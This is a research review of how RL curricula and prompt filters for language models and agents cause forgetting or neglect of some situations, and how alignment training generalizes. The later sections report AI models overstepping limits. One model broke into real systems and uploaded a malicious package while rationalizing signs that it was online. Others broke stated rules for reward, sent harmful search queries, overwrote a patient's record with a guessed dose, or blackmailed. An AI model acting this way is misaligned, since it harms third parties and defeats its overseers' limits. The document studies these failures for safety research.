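Filters also drop prompts that are too hard. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), this avoids the damage training on them can do but cannot preserve the base model's ability on those prompts. The paper instead proposes a penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model on prompts that rarely produce a correct answer in a group of eight sampled answers. A penalty applied equally to all prompts would hold back learning on the easy ones and still protect some of the vulnerable ones too little.

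### Reviewing mastered prompts

A developer can also revisit the prompts themselves. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues describe training as a constant exchange in which some prompts enter the set of mastered ones and others leave it, which they call correct-set turnover. Their method, ReMind, schedules reviews as follows:

1. When all eight rollouts for a prompt are correct, the prompt joins a queue with probability 0.25.
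2. At every fifth step, prompts from the front of the queue replace up to 10% of the batch. Reviews thus take up about 2% of all training prompts.
3. The current policy generates new rollouts for these prompts. If all of them are correct, the prompt leaves the queue. Otherwise it goes to the back of the queue.

If the policy now fails every time, the review gives no gradient, whereas replaying a stored solution would still teach the policy something.

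In one audit of a ReMind run, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) had mixed results. This is not the share of prompts the policy forgot, because the audit counts reviews, and a prompt that fails one returns for another, which raises the failure rate. A prompt can also pass eight rollouts by chance without being fully mastered. If the policy had a constant success rate of 97% on every prompt in the queue, about 22% of reviews would have mixed results without any forgetting.

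A controlled comparison gives better evidence that the decline is real. Starting from the same checkpoint, Qin and colleagues reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They counted a prompt as retained only if all 16 rollouts were correct. At the time of the delayed review, fewer prompts were retained in the delayed run than in the immediate one, and the gap grew with the delay. Both runs used the same prompts, so lucky passes at the start cannot explain the gap.

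ReMind also improved results on other problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on difficult problems with images and tested it on eight benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25% |
| GRPO, reviewing random mastered prompts | 62.40% |
| GRPO, reviewing any earlier prompts at random | 62.92% |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06% |
| DAPO | 61.02% |
| DAPO with ReMind | 64.46% |

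ReMind raised average accuracy by 3.81 points over GRPO and 3.44 over DAPO. Reviewing random earlier prompts accounted for 2.67 of the 3.81 points, so most of the gain did not depend on identifying mastered prompts. Three further ReMind runs averaged 64.18%, with almost no variation, but the paper reports only one run for GRPO and for each random method. Using 4% or 10% of training prompts for reviews worked slightly worse than using 2%, perhaps because the reviews displaced too many new prompts.

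ReMind helped most on problems that the original model solved only occasionally. Qin and colleagues tested 292 validation problems on which that model's success rate was above zero but no higher than 50%. The rate fell to zero on 11.0% of them after GRPO and on 6.8% after ReMind. On the 137 problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time, GRPO raised average accuracy from 4.7% to 44.3%, but the success rate fell on 24.1% of them. Some of these declines may be chance, since one fewer success in 64 attempts counted as a decline.

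### How often solved prompts stay solved

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, drew the opposite practical conclusion from RL on tool calls, in which a model requests a function such as a database search. Across most of training, a prompt whose rollouts were all correct in one epoch had an above 80% chance of being all correct again in the next for single requests, and above 90% for longer conversations. Only around 20% of the prompts gave a reward gradient, so they skipped prompts whose rollouts had all been correct in the last one or two epochs.

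This filter, combined with a method that used only some of the rollouts for each update, made training 1.7 times as fast on single requests and 2.6 times as fast on conversations, without reducing tool-calling accuracy. Scores on four general benchmarks were unchanged or slightly higher after RL. The text describes the skipping as temporary, but the printed formula selects each epoch's prompts only from those of the previous epoch, so following it literally would exclude skipped prompts permanently.

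Two other papers measured retention over shorter and longer periods. *MCPO* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with DAPO's filter turned off, average accuracy on math prompts whose 16 rollouts had all just been correct was about 95% one training step later. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints throughout a math run. The proportion of problems that an earlier policy could solve and a later one could not was often above 10% and reached 35% between distant checkpoints.

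| Study | Task | What counted as solved | Time until the next test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Math | 16 of 16 correct | One training step | Average accuracy about 95% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calls | All rollouts correct | One epoch | Over 80% or over 90% still all correct |
| Qin and colleagues | Problems with images | 8 of 8 correct | Until review | 79% of reviews all correct |
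| Zeng and colleagues | Math | Solvable at the earlier checkpoint | Up to hundreds of steps | Up to 35% of problems lost |

Retention of just over 80% for single tool requests is close to the 79% in ReMind's reviews, but Liu and colleagues treat that level of retention as a reason to save rollouts, while Qin and colleagues treat the roughly one-fifth that is lost as worth preventing. Both conclusions can be right if a developer usually skips mastered prompts but occasionally checks them.

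The time between a prompt's appearances explains part of the remaining difference. The tool-calling datasets had 2,300 and 2,600 prompts, so with a batch size of 128, for instance, an epoch would take about 20 steps, and any prompt that slipped would soon produce a gradient again. ReMind's dataset had 123,000 prompts and a batch size of 256, so without reviews a prompt would not return for about 480 steps. Small losses per epoch can also add up. If 10% of mastered prompts slipped in each epoch and none recovered, only 35% would remain after ten epochs. In practice some recover, and prompts with a longer record of success may be less likely to slip.

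The definition of mastery matters most over short periods. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, prompts that passed all 16 rollouts would have an average true success rate of 17/18, or about 94%, even without an update. The observed 95% could therefore largely result from selecting prompts with perfect scores. Many prompts in the actual runs had success rates close to 1, so some of the decline is probably real, but Liao and colleagues did not report retesting the same policy, which would separate the real decline from the effect of selection.

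The type of task may matter too. Tool calls are short and follow a fixed format, and Liu and colleagues found that the policy's choices were much more predictable in them than in its reasoning. ReMind trained on problems that another model had failed in four attempts, so the policy may have only barely learned many of them. On the 87 validation problems that its original model had solved more than 90% of the time, average accuracy went from 98.1% to 97.8% under GRPO. No study has varied the task, time span and prior ability separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

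### Penalties that limit drift

Replay and review both use extra training data to counter forgetting. MCPO, the method that Liao and colleagues propose, instead penalizes changes in the policy's responses to mastered prompts. For each token of a response, let d be the change in its log-probability since the last gradient step. The penalty is zero while |d| is at most 0.01. For larger changes it is

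(eᵈ − d − 1) − c,

where c is the value of eᵈ − d − 1 at the edge of the free range, so the penalty starts from zero there and grows roughly with the square of the change.

The penalty is measured against the previous step rather than the original model, so it protects abilities that the policy learned during RL but allows slow drift. If a token's log-probability fell by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, its probability would drop to 37% of the original value without incurring any penalty. The method also has to generate rollouts for a prompt to determine whether it is mastered, so it cannot protect prompts that a pre-rollout filter skips.

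MCPO also gives more weight to prompts that the policy solves more than half the time. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 44.6% on the AIME 2024 math competition when trained with MCPO, compared with 40.0% with DAPO. The drift penalty alone gave 44.2% and the reweighting alone 40.4%, so the penalty accounted for most of the gain. But the competition has only 30 problems, and with eight attempts at each, the improvement is 11 more correct answers out of 240. When Qin and colleagues ran MCPO on their own image problems, it scored 61.30%, about one point above GRPO and almost three below ReMind.

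The more common penalty for moving away from a reference model also acts on mastered prompts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this penalty separately by training with GRPO on 190 math problems whose 512 rollouts were either all correct or all wrong. The advantages vanished, and the reference penalty dominated the update. Such prompts therefore limit how far the policy moves but do little to improve it.

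The reference penalty may not preserve the right behavior. If the reference model solved a prompt 10% of the time and RL raised this to nearly 100%, the penalty pulls the policy back toward 10%. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the penalty left more unrecovered loss on math than replay and reduced the gain attained. On coding, where the model already had high pass@64 before RL, a stronger penalty preserved most of this coverage but sharply limited learning. The penalty did not reliably prevent training from collapsing at high learning rates, while runs with replay remained stable.

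### Applying these results to refusals and honesty

All these studies measured reasoning, coding, tool use or problem-solving with images and video, in models with at most 14 billion parameters. None tested whether a policy keeps declining harmful requests or admitting uncertainty after prompts that call for these behaviors drop out of training, so applying the results to refusals or honesty is an inference.

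The mechanism does not depend on the subject of a prompt. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the response to a harmful request that the policy always declines can drift just as the answer to a mastered math problem can. Refusals could drift more than math answers, because math problems share many skills and training on one often helps with another, whereas rewarding a policy for completing tasks may discourage it from declining some of them. Refusals could also drift less, because they are often short and formulaic, which might make them as stable as tool calls. With a learned reward model, some reward gradient would remain even if every response were a refusal, because such a model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score.

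When the policy learned the behavior may also matter. A reference penalty can help preserve refusals that the model gave before RL, but it works against those the model has only recently learned through RL.

A developer could track behavior on prompts that stop being trained by testing every checkpoint on a fixed set of them. This would require far more rollouts per prompt than training uses. If the refusal rate on a prompt fell from 99.9% to 99%, the policy would comply ten times as often, but a sample of eight rollouts would still contain only refusals 92% of the time.

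## Choosing training environments adaptively

The filters described so far select prompts from a fixed pool. When an agent trains in simulated environments, a curriculum can also vary the environments themselves. Most research on such curricula uses small games and simulated robots, where a developer can change the environment freely and sometimes calculate how well the best possible agent would do. This research includes strong evidence that adaptive selection can find rare situations, but also clear cases in which it trains the agent for conditions that differ from those it will face.

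### Regret as a selection score

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced unsupervised environment design (UED) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In UED, the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the parameter settings, called levels, on which the agent trains.

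Domain randomization, the simplest method, draws levels from a fixed distribution. An algorithm could instead look for the levels where the agent earns least, but it would then tend to build mazes with no path to the goal. Dennis and colleagues therefore use regret. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

Regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return, or total reward, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy can do better there, and so does a maze the agent has mastered. High regret means that some policy would do much better than the current one. If training reaches an equilibrium between the agent and a regret-maximizing curriculum, the agent has a minimax regret policy, whose worst regret over all levels is as low as possible.

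The best return on a level is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent on the same levels. A later method, robust prioritized level replay, instead keeps a buffer of levels with high estimated regret. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as choosing at random, for each episode, whether to estimate regret on a new level without training on it or to train on a level from the buffer. Unlike a pre-rollout filter, the method therefore keeps measuring performance on randomly drawn inputs.

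### Facts the agent cannot see

Jiang and colleagues identified a problem they call curriculum-induced covariate shift. A curriculum changes how often each kind of level comes up. If the levels differ in a way the agent cannot observe, the best policy for the curriculum may be wrong at deployment. For example, a self-driving car that trains mostly on roads with invisible ice may learn to drive slowly in good weather.

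One of their experiments ends with the agent choosing to eat either an apple or a banana. A hidden fact determines which is correct. The agent earns 3 for correctly choosing the apple, 10 for correctly choosing the banana, and nothing for a wrong choice. In the target distribution, the apple is correct 70% of the time.

| Share of levels where the apple is correct | Expected return from the apple | Expected return from the banana |
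|---|---|---|
| 70% (target distribution) | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| 77% (exactly 10/13) | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 85% | 2.55 | 1.50 |

An agent trained where the apple is correct 85% of the time learns to eat the apple. At deployment it earns 2.1 on average instead of 3. More training would not help, because the apple is the better choice in the training distribution.

Maximizing regret shifts the frequencies in this way. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on levels where the apple is correct and zero elsewhere, so the curriculum selects apple levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret is 10 on banana levels, so the curriculum selects those instead. The curriculum and the agent reach equilibrium only when the apple is correct in 10/13 of the levels and the agent eats the banana 10/13 of the time. This policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret, 2.31, but it earns about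 2.79 in the target distribution, less than always eating the banana.

If the agent could see which fruit was correct, it would not matter how often each kind of level appeared, as long as both kept appearing. When this is hidden, even a very large network is in the same position as the threshold learner in the four-group example. No policy can be right in two situations that look identical but require different actions, so their relative frequency determines which one it gets wrong.

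### SAMPLR's correction

The simplest fix, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to sample the hidden fact at its true frequency and let the curriculum control everything else. In the fruit task, the curriculum could still vary the number of rooms the agent must cross. But the agent then gets no extra practice with rare hidden conditions such as ice.

Their method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum control the hidden facts too and corrects the updates:

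1. The curriculum picks a level with high estimated regret, such as a very icy track.
2. At each step, SAMPLR calculates how likely each setting of the hidden facts would be in the target distribution, given what has happened in the episode so far.
3. It draws a setting with these probabilities and puts it into a second simulator, which is otherwise in the same state as the first.
4. It carries out the agent's action in the second simulator and uses the resulting reward and next state for the update.

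In the driving experiment, each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with an average of about 6%. After a car has crossed four icy tiles and six dry ones, the distribution becomes Beta(5, 21), with an average of 19%. Even if the curriculum has put ice on 60% of the track, the training updates use a 19% chance of ice for the tiles ahead. The agent thus practices situations that arise on icy tracks without learning to expect too much ice.

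Importance weighting could also correct the frequencies by giving each episode a weight equal to the target probability of its hidden facts divided by their probability under the curriculum. If apples are correct in 85% of training levels, apple levels get a weight of 0.7/0.85 ≈ 0.82 and banana levels get 0.3/0.15 = 2, which restores the expected returns of 2.1 and 3.

When there are many hidden facts, however, their weights are multiplied together. Suppose a track has 50 tiles, each with a 5% chance of ice in the target distribution and a 20% chance under the curriculum. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted episodes would be equivalent to only one or two unweighted ones. Weighting would also cancel the curriculum's intended emphasis on ice. SAMPLR keeps that emphasis and corrects only what the agent learns to expect will happen next.

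Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, SAMPLR's policy is within ε of optimal on the histories that arise in every level, including rare ones. Optimal here means the best decisions given the target distribution and what the agent has observed. Ordinary training on the target distribution limits only the average shortfall, so the shortfall on a rare level can still be large. The proof assumes that the curriculum keeps showing every setting that occurs in the target distribution, much as importance weighting requires positive selection probabilities.

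### Results on fruit and ice

In the full fruit task, the agent had to cross up to eight rooms and kick open locked doors before it could choose a fruit. After 200 million steps, domain randomization leveled off at an average return of about 1, and robust replay without a correction did worse. With naive grounding, which is equivalent to SAMPLR in this task, the agent learned to eat the banana whenever it reached the fruit and completed more complex levels.

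In the driving task, agents trained on randomly generated tracks and then drove longer Formula 1 tracks. The table shows average returns over ten runs:

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust replay | Replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
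| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did about as well as naive grounding on the target distribution and clearly better on tracks with at least 40% ice. Uncorrected replay failed by showing the agent less ice than domain randomization did, not by making the agent too cautious, as the opening example would suggest. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happened because ice-free tracks allow much higher returns and therefore higher regret. A curriculum based on regret can thus neglect a rare, difficult region because less reward is available there.

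SAMPLR also had ideal conditions in this experiment. The second simulator was a perfect model of the first, and the method had access to the true distribution of ice.

### Rare situations that reveal a wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the strongest argument for selecting by regret. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. In one of the paper's environments, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is almost always in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese behaves correctly on nearly every training level, so only levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals.

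Suppose these distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so a training run that ends within 0.01 of the optimum may leave the wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall. They also prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has a shortfall of at most ε under any deployment distribution over the same levels. A regret-maximizing curriculum would move the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to follow it. The ε bound assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. If some facts are hidden, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

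Levels that are rare in random sampling can be common in the buffer. For example, if one random level in 1,000 is distinguishing, estimating regret on 100,000 levels finds about 100 distinguishing ones. A buffer with room for 1,000 levels could keep them all, and they would make up 10% of its contents.

In the experiments, the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Domain randomization needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the three environments, and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%. The most robust combination was ACCEL, which also makes small edits to levels in the buffer, with exact regret values from a solver. It learned the right goal in all three environments at every positive share tested.

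Estimated regret was less reliable. In one environment, the agent collected keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key there wasted time. The estimator treated the highest return so far on a level as the best possible. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so its estimate of the best return was too low and those levels appeared to have little regret. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomization. The curriculum undersampled the levels that would have corrected the agent, much as uncertainty sampling undersamples regions where the learner is wrongly confident.

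The method also needs a way to reach distinguishing levels. When the training distribution contained none, ACCEL could still learn the right goal if its edits could create them, but replay alone could not. The reward must also be correct in these rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be in practice.

### Regret that no training can reduce

Regret can be high even when the agent can't improve. In the fruit example, the agent can't reduce its worst-case regret below 2.31, because regret compares it with the best policy for each level, which happens to pick the correct fruit. If the same agent also had to learn mazes with a maximum regret of 2, a regret-maximizing curriculum would keep choosing the fruit levels and neglect the mazes.

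Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They demonstrated it with a game of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent is told which one, and the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In the rest the answer is hidden, and rewards are ten times as large. Guessing at random in these levels gets an average reward of −9.7, while a policy that happens to know the answer gets 10, so the regret is 19.7. Regret in a level with a visible answer can never exceed 2. Robust replay with exact regret values therefore trained the agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. The agent also failed when the answer was visible, although it could have achieved a perfect score by using the answer it was given.

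Their remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds, starting with training on the levels with the highest regret. It then sets aside the levels that the agent cannot tell apart from these, keeps the agent's behavior on them fixed, and minimizes the worst regret among the others. In theory, each round preserves the guarantees of earlier rounds and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi matched replay when the answer was hidden and was perfect when it was visible. In a robot-walking test where the curriculum could also choose levels with an unguessable action, a simulated cheetah earned a return of 321 with ReMiDi and −19 with replay.

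Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain irreducible regret. They say stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because imperfect estimates of regret make it less severe. Better estimates would therefore help with the keys and chests but could make stagnation worse. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that this problem gets worse as the environment gets larger.

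Another option is to score levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses such a score to favor levels that the agent solves only some of the time. The score is low for the hidden levels, since p is 1/64, but it would reach its maximum for a hidden choice between two options, which the agent guesses correctly half the time.

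### When the learner itself deteriorates

A curriculum can also stall because the agent is losing its ability to learn. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, using Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks in three sizes. They trained their agents with PPO, which trains a policy together with a critic, a network that predicts returns. Most runs lasted two billion steps.

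In the largest tasks, replay kept giving high priority to levels with low learnability and low success rates. This resembles regret stagnation, but the researchers did not establish that the regret was irreducible. They found that the network's parameters kept growing, its internal representations became less varied, and the critic became worse at ranking situations by their actual returns, which suggests a different problem. The priority score was computed from the critic's prediction errors, so a deteriorating critic could affect which levels the agent saw next.

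They then left the curriculum rule unchanged and stabilized the learner by limiting the size of its parameters and having the critic predict a probability for each range of returns instead of a single return. Success rates and returns rose with all three adaptive curricula. When training on small tasks continued to five billion steps, the ordinary agent's return declined while the stabilized agent's kept rising. In a run that moved from small tasks to medium ones and back, the stabilized agent kept more of what it had learned on the medium tasks.

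The same changes helped under domain randomization, so this kind of deterioration can occur without adaptive selection. The experiments don't show which of the symptoms caused the poor performance. But they show that performance in a region can improve little even while its selection probability stays high, which a count of selected inputs would not reveal.

### Regret for language models

Researchers have already applied some of these methods to language models. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) select prompts with high estimated regret and rewrite them into new ones. In online training, they estimate regret as the reward of the best sampled response minus the average reward. With Gemma-2-9B, the method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 52.6% to 62.4%. But the estimate has the same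 weakness as the one in the keys-and-chests task. If every sampled response scores 0.2 and a response scoring 0.9 is possible, the true regret is 0.7 but the estimate is zero.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) trains one language model both to write training environments as computer programs and to solve them. It estimates regret as the agent's reward with a hint minus its reward without one, and uses this difference as the model's reward for designing the environment. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks by 5.3 points over the best fixed set of environments.

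A hint can reveal a failure that all the agent's unaided attempts share, but it could also create irreducible regret. Suppose a program requires a secret code that appears only in the hint. The agent succeeds with the hint and fails without it, so the designer keeps receiving a high reward for a task from which the agent learns nothing. The paper describes its environments as fully observed, but its introductory example is a word-guessing game with a hidden target.

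Many other curricula for language-model agents use success rates instead. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* describes one, SCALER, which adjusts difficulty to keep accuracy near a target and also changes which environments are in use. Such a rule would favor a task that depends on a coin flip, because nearly every group would have mixed rewards. But the updates would be only noise unless the policy could memorize the outcomes.

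Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, argue that a curriculum built around an agent's failures is too narrow, because it mainly covers mistakes in situations the agent already reaches from the initial environments. They made tasks progressively harder by adding steps, changing the situation or requiring a rarer skill. These changes did not depend on the agent's behavior, and its success rate was used only to decide when it moved on to the next task. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 71.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 62.9% when its own failures guided the new tasks. Both figures come from the best of the checkpoints tested every ten steps, so both are probably somewhat inflated.

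This approach can also neglect regions of behavior. From 47,678 existing environments, the researchers kept 127 that passed checks for quality and difficulty, then added newly generated ones. One requirement was that Claude Opus 5 succeed in at most half of its attempts. The scheduling rule, as printed, also never returns to a task once the agent has succeeded in at least seven of eight attempts.

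### What depends on a small simulated world

Curriculum-induced covariate shift should also affect language-model agents, since they often lack facts that determine the right action. For example, an agent that tidies a company's files may be unable to tell whether a backup exists. If agents fail more often when there is no backup, a curriculum that favors failures will overrepresent those cases, and the agent may learn to ask for confirmation too often. A curriculum that favors cases with a backup could make it delete files too freely. Irreducible regret should affect language-model agents for the same reason.

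SAMPLR's full correction is harder to transfer because it needs a simulator that can return to any state with different hidden facts, and a way to calculate how likely those facts are given everything the agent has seen. Both are feasible for tiles of ice but much harder for a long conversation or a live website. Naive grounding requires less. A developer who knows roughly how often backups exist can fix that frequency in the task generator and let the curriculum vary the rest, although the agent then gets no extra practice with the rarer case.

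The results on goal misgeneralization depend on scale in a different way. In a small maze, a curriculum can use little compute to test huge numbers of random levels and find the few that expose a wrong goal, and a solver can calculate the regret exactly. A language-model agent may need dozens of steps to attempt one task, so random search would find far fewer rare cases with the same compute. A generator that writes new tasks could make up for this if it can produce situations that expose a wrong goal and score them correctly. Success with mathematics or command-line tasks does not show that a generator can do this for situations that test an agent's goals.

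## Behavior in situations alignment training left out, and how to find them

When a selection rule neglects a region, the damage depends on how well alignment training in other regions generalizes to it. Several studies have measured this generalization, but in all of them the designers created the gap in training by choosing in advance what data to train on or what to reward, not by using an adaptive rule. The results are therefore evidence of how missing alignment training affects behavior, but not of how often adaptive selection causes such gaps.

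### Agents whose safety training came from chat

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested open-weight models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an agent uses tools simulated by another language model. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine without saying what the new dose should be. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a number and overwrote the patient's record.

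A language model scored each attempt for safety from 0 to 3. Before Plaut trained them, the four models scored between 1.39 and 1.74, although their developers had already given them safety training. The models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut suggests that the developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agentic tasks. This is consistent with a gap in what that training covered, but Plaut did not examine the developers' data, so the result does not prove there was one.

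Kutasov and colleagues modified their RL environments for harmlessness, which mostly contained a harmful request with little or no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). They kept the users' messages but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model never had to act as an agent. Even so, adding some of these modified environments to the training mix made the model improve faster on tests where it could do harm as an agent, though the effect was small but significant. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, it is impossible to tell from this experiment which of them helped.

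In a more serious case, Claude models broke into real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, according to an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet, a failure Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

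Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included a few environments designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. For the second version, the developers left these environments out and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. The difference in scores was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the environments out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

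A later experiment supports this. Anthropic resumed RL training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's run, using a broader set of alignment environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 at the checkpoint to 2. It fell only to 4 in the released model, which came from the same checkpoint. The tests used 12 simulated scenarios, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

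### Task training that erodes safety

Safety training that covers a situation can also lose its effect when later training rewards only success at a task. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) took Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and trained them with RL to answer questions using a search engine. All the training questions were harmless, and the reward depended only on the correct answer and the right format.

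The RL-trained models' refusal scores on harmful requests stayed within a point of the original models' scores. The models often turned the request into a harmless search, for instance for the legal consequences of money laundering. But when the researchers got them to start searching before they could refuse, the RL-trained models sent a series of harmful queries. The safety score of these queries was up to 68.6% lower than the original model's for Qwen and up to 69.6% lower for Llama. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favors queries that closely match the request.

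To repair the damage, they compared the original model's internal activations for harmful and harmless searches and took the difference between the averages as a direction d. During RL, they penalized queries whose activation h pointed in that direction:

r = r_task − λ · max(0, h · d),

where r_task is the usual reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and both vectors have length 1. In the two models they tested, this restored search safety to its original level within 200 training steps. Accuracy on the questions hardly changed, and the penalty added 0.3% to the computing cost.

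The training questions were still all harmless, but about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side, so the penalty could still have an effect. A penalty on a random direction had no effect. Training on harmless inputs can therefore protect behavior on harmful ones if the model represents both along the same direction. But the researchers used 600 harmful instructions to find that direction, so a developer must know what the training left out to use the method. They also tested the repair only with the kind of trigger that had exposed the problem.

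In the search experiments, the reward did not account for safety. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Xinjie Shen (2026) studied tasks in which breaking a stated rule increases the reward. For example, the instructions limit how many requests an agent may send to an outside service, but requests beyond the limit still work and let it finish more jobs. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. On tasks of this type, the original model finished without breaking a rule in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone lowered this to 25.0%, while subtracting 1 from the reward for any violation raised it to 91.7%.

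When the instructions allowed more requests, the model trained with the penalty used the extra permission in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 68.8% for the original model, so the penalty did not simply teach it to make fewer requests.

Reducing the share of tasks that reward rule-breaking delayed the bad behavior but did not prevent it. When these tasks made up a quarter of the training data, the rate of profitable violations was 18.8%, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training on such tasks alone. With further training, the rate under the mixture rose to 97.9%. A region's share of the effective training distribution is therefore a poor guide to its influence unless the developer also considers how long training lasts and what the reward favors.

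Plaut found much less erosion. He first trained the four models on preferences for safe behavior, then on preferences for helpful behavior, using DPO both times. If S denotes the safety score after a given sequence of training, the share of the safety gain that persisted is

(S_safety then helpfulness − S_helpfulness only) / (S_safety only − S_helpfulness only).

This averaged 84%, ranging from 64% to 105% across models and settings. When the order was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the effect of helpfulness training persisted on average after safety training.

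Helpfulness training used the same tasks as safety training, so the models still practiced in these situations, but without the reward for safety. Removing only the reward is a milder test than removing the situations. The DPO penalty also kept the models close to their safety-trained versions during the second stage. Plaut doubts that this explains the result, because the first stage had an equally strong penalty and changed the models far more, but he has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. His results don't contradict those of Yang and colleagues, because he tested ordinary tasks, while the search models looked as safe as before until the researchers made them search first.

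### How far alignment training carries over

Shen also tested whether the penalty helped in kinds of tasks the model had not practiced. During training, the model had only dealt with limits on resources. In the new tasks, it had to prepare work for release while the requirements for evidence and approval changed along the way. The table shows how often it finished without breaking a rule:

| New tasks | Trained on task reward alone | Trained with the penalty |
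|---|---|---|
| The evidence requirements change | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| An approval brings new requirements | 27.1% | 62.5% |

Both models did essentially all the work the tasks called for, so they differed in how they did it. When Shen moved the changing evidence requirements to settings such as warehouses and financial settlement, the gain ranged from 12.5 to 50 percentage points. The gain was only 10.9 points when the tasks combined changing evidence with changing permissions.

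Some of the protection also carried over from software repair to resource allocation. A model trained with the penalty on repair tasks alone committed profitable violations in 27.4% of attempts at allocation tasks, compared with 45.2% without the penalty. The baseline in all these comparisons is a model trained on the task reward alone. Such training can itself increase violations, so the comparisons may overstate the improvement over the original model. The new tasks were also built the same way as the training tasks, and their instructions stated the rules, which are left unstated in many real situations.

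For Claude, the content of the training data mattered more than its resemblance to the test. Training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios much like the test, with responses that explained the model's values, lowered misbehavior from 22% to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with 3 million tokens of chat in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma but takes no action itself. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's principles better, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

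Training on the chats also generalized better than training on the test-like scenarios, as measured by a broad alignment assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on test-like scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from them it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that improvements made before RL persisted through it. But their RL environments targeted harmlessness, so the experiment did not test whether the improvements would survive a long run that rewards only task success.

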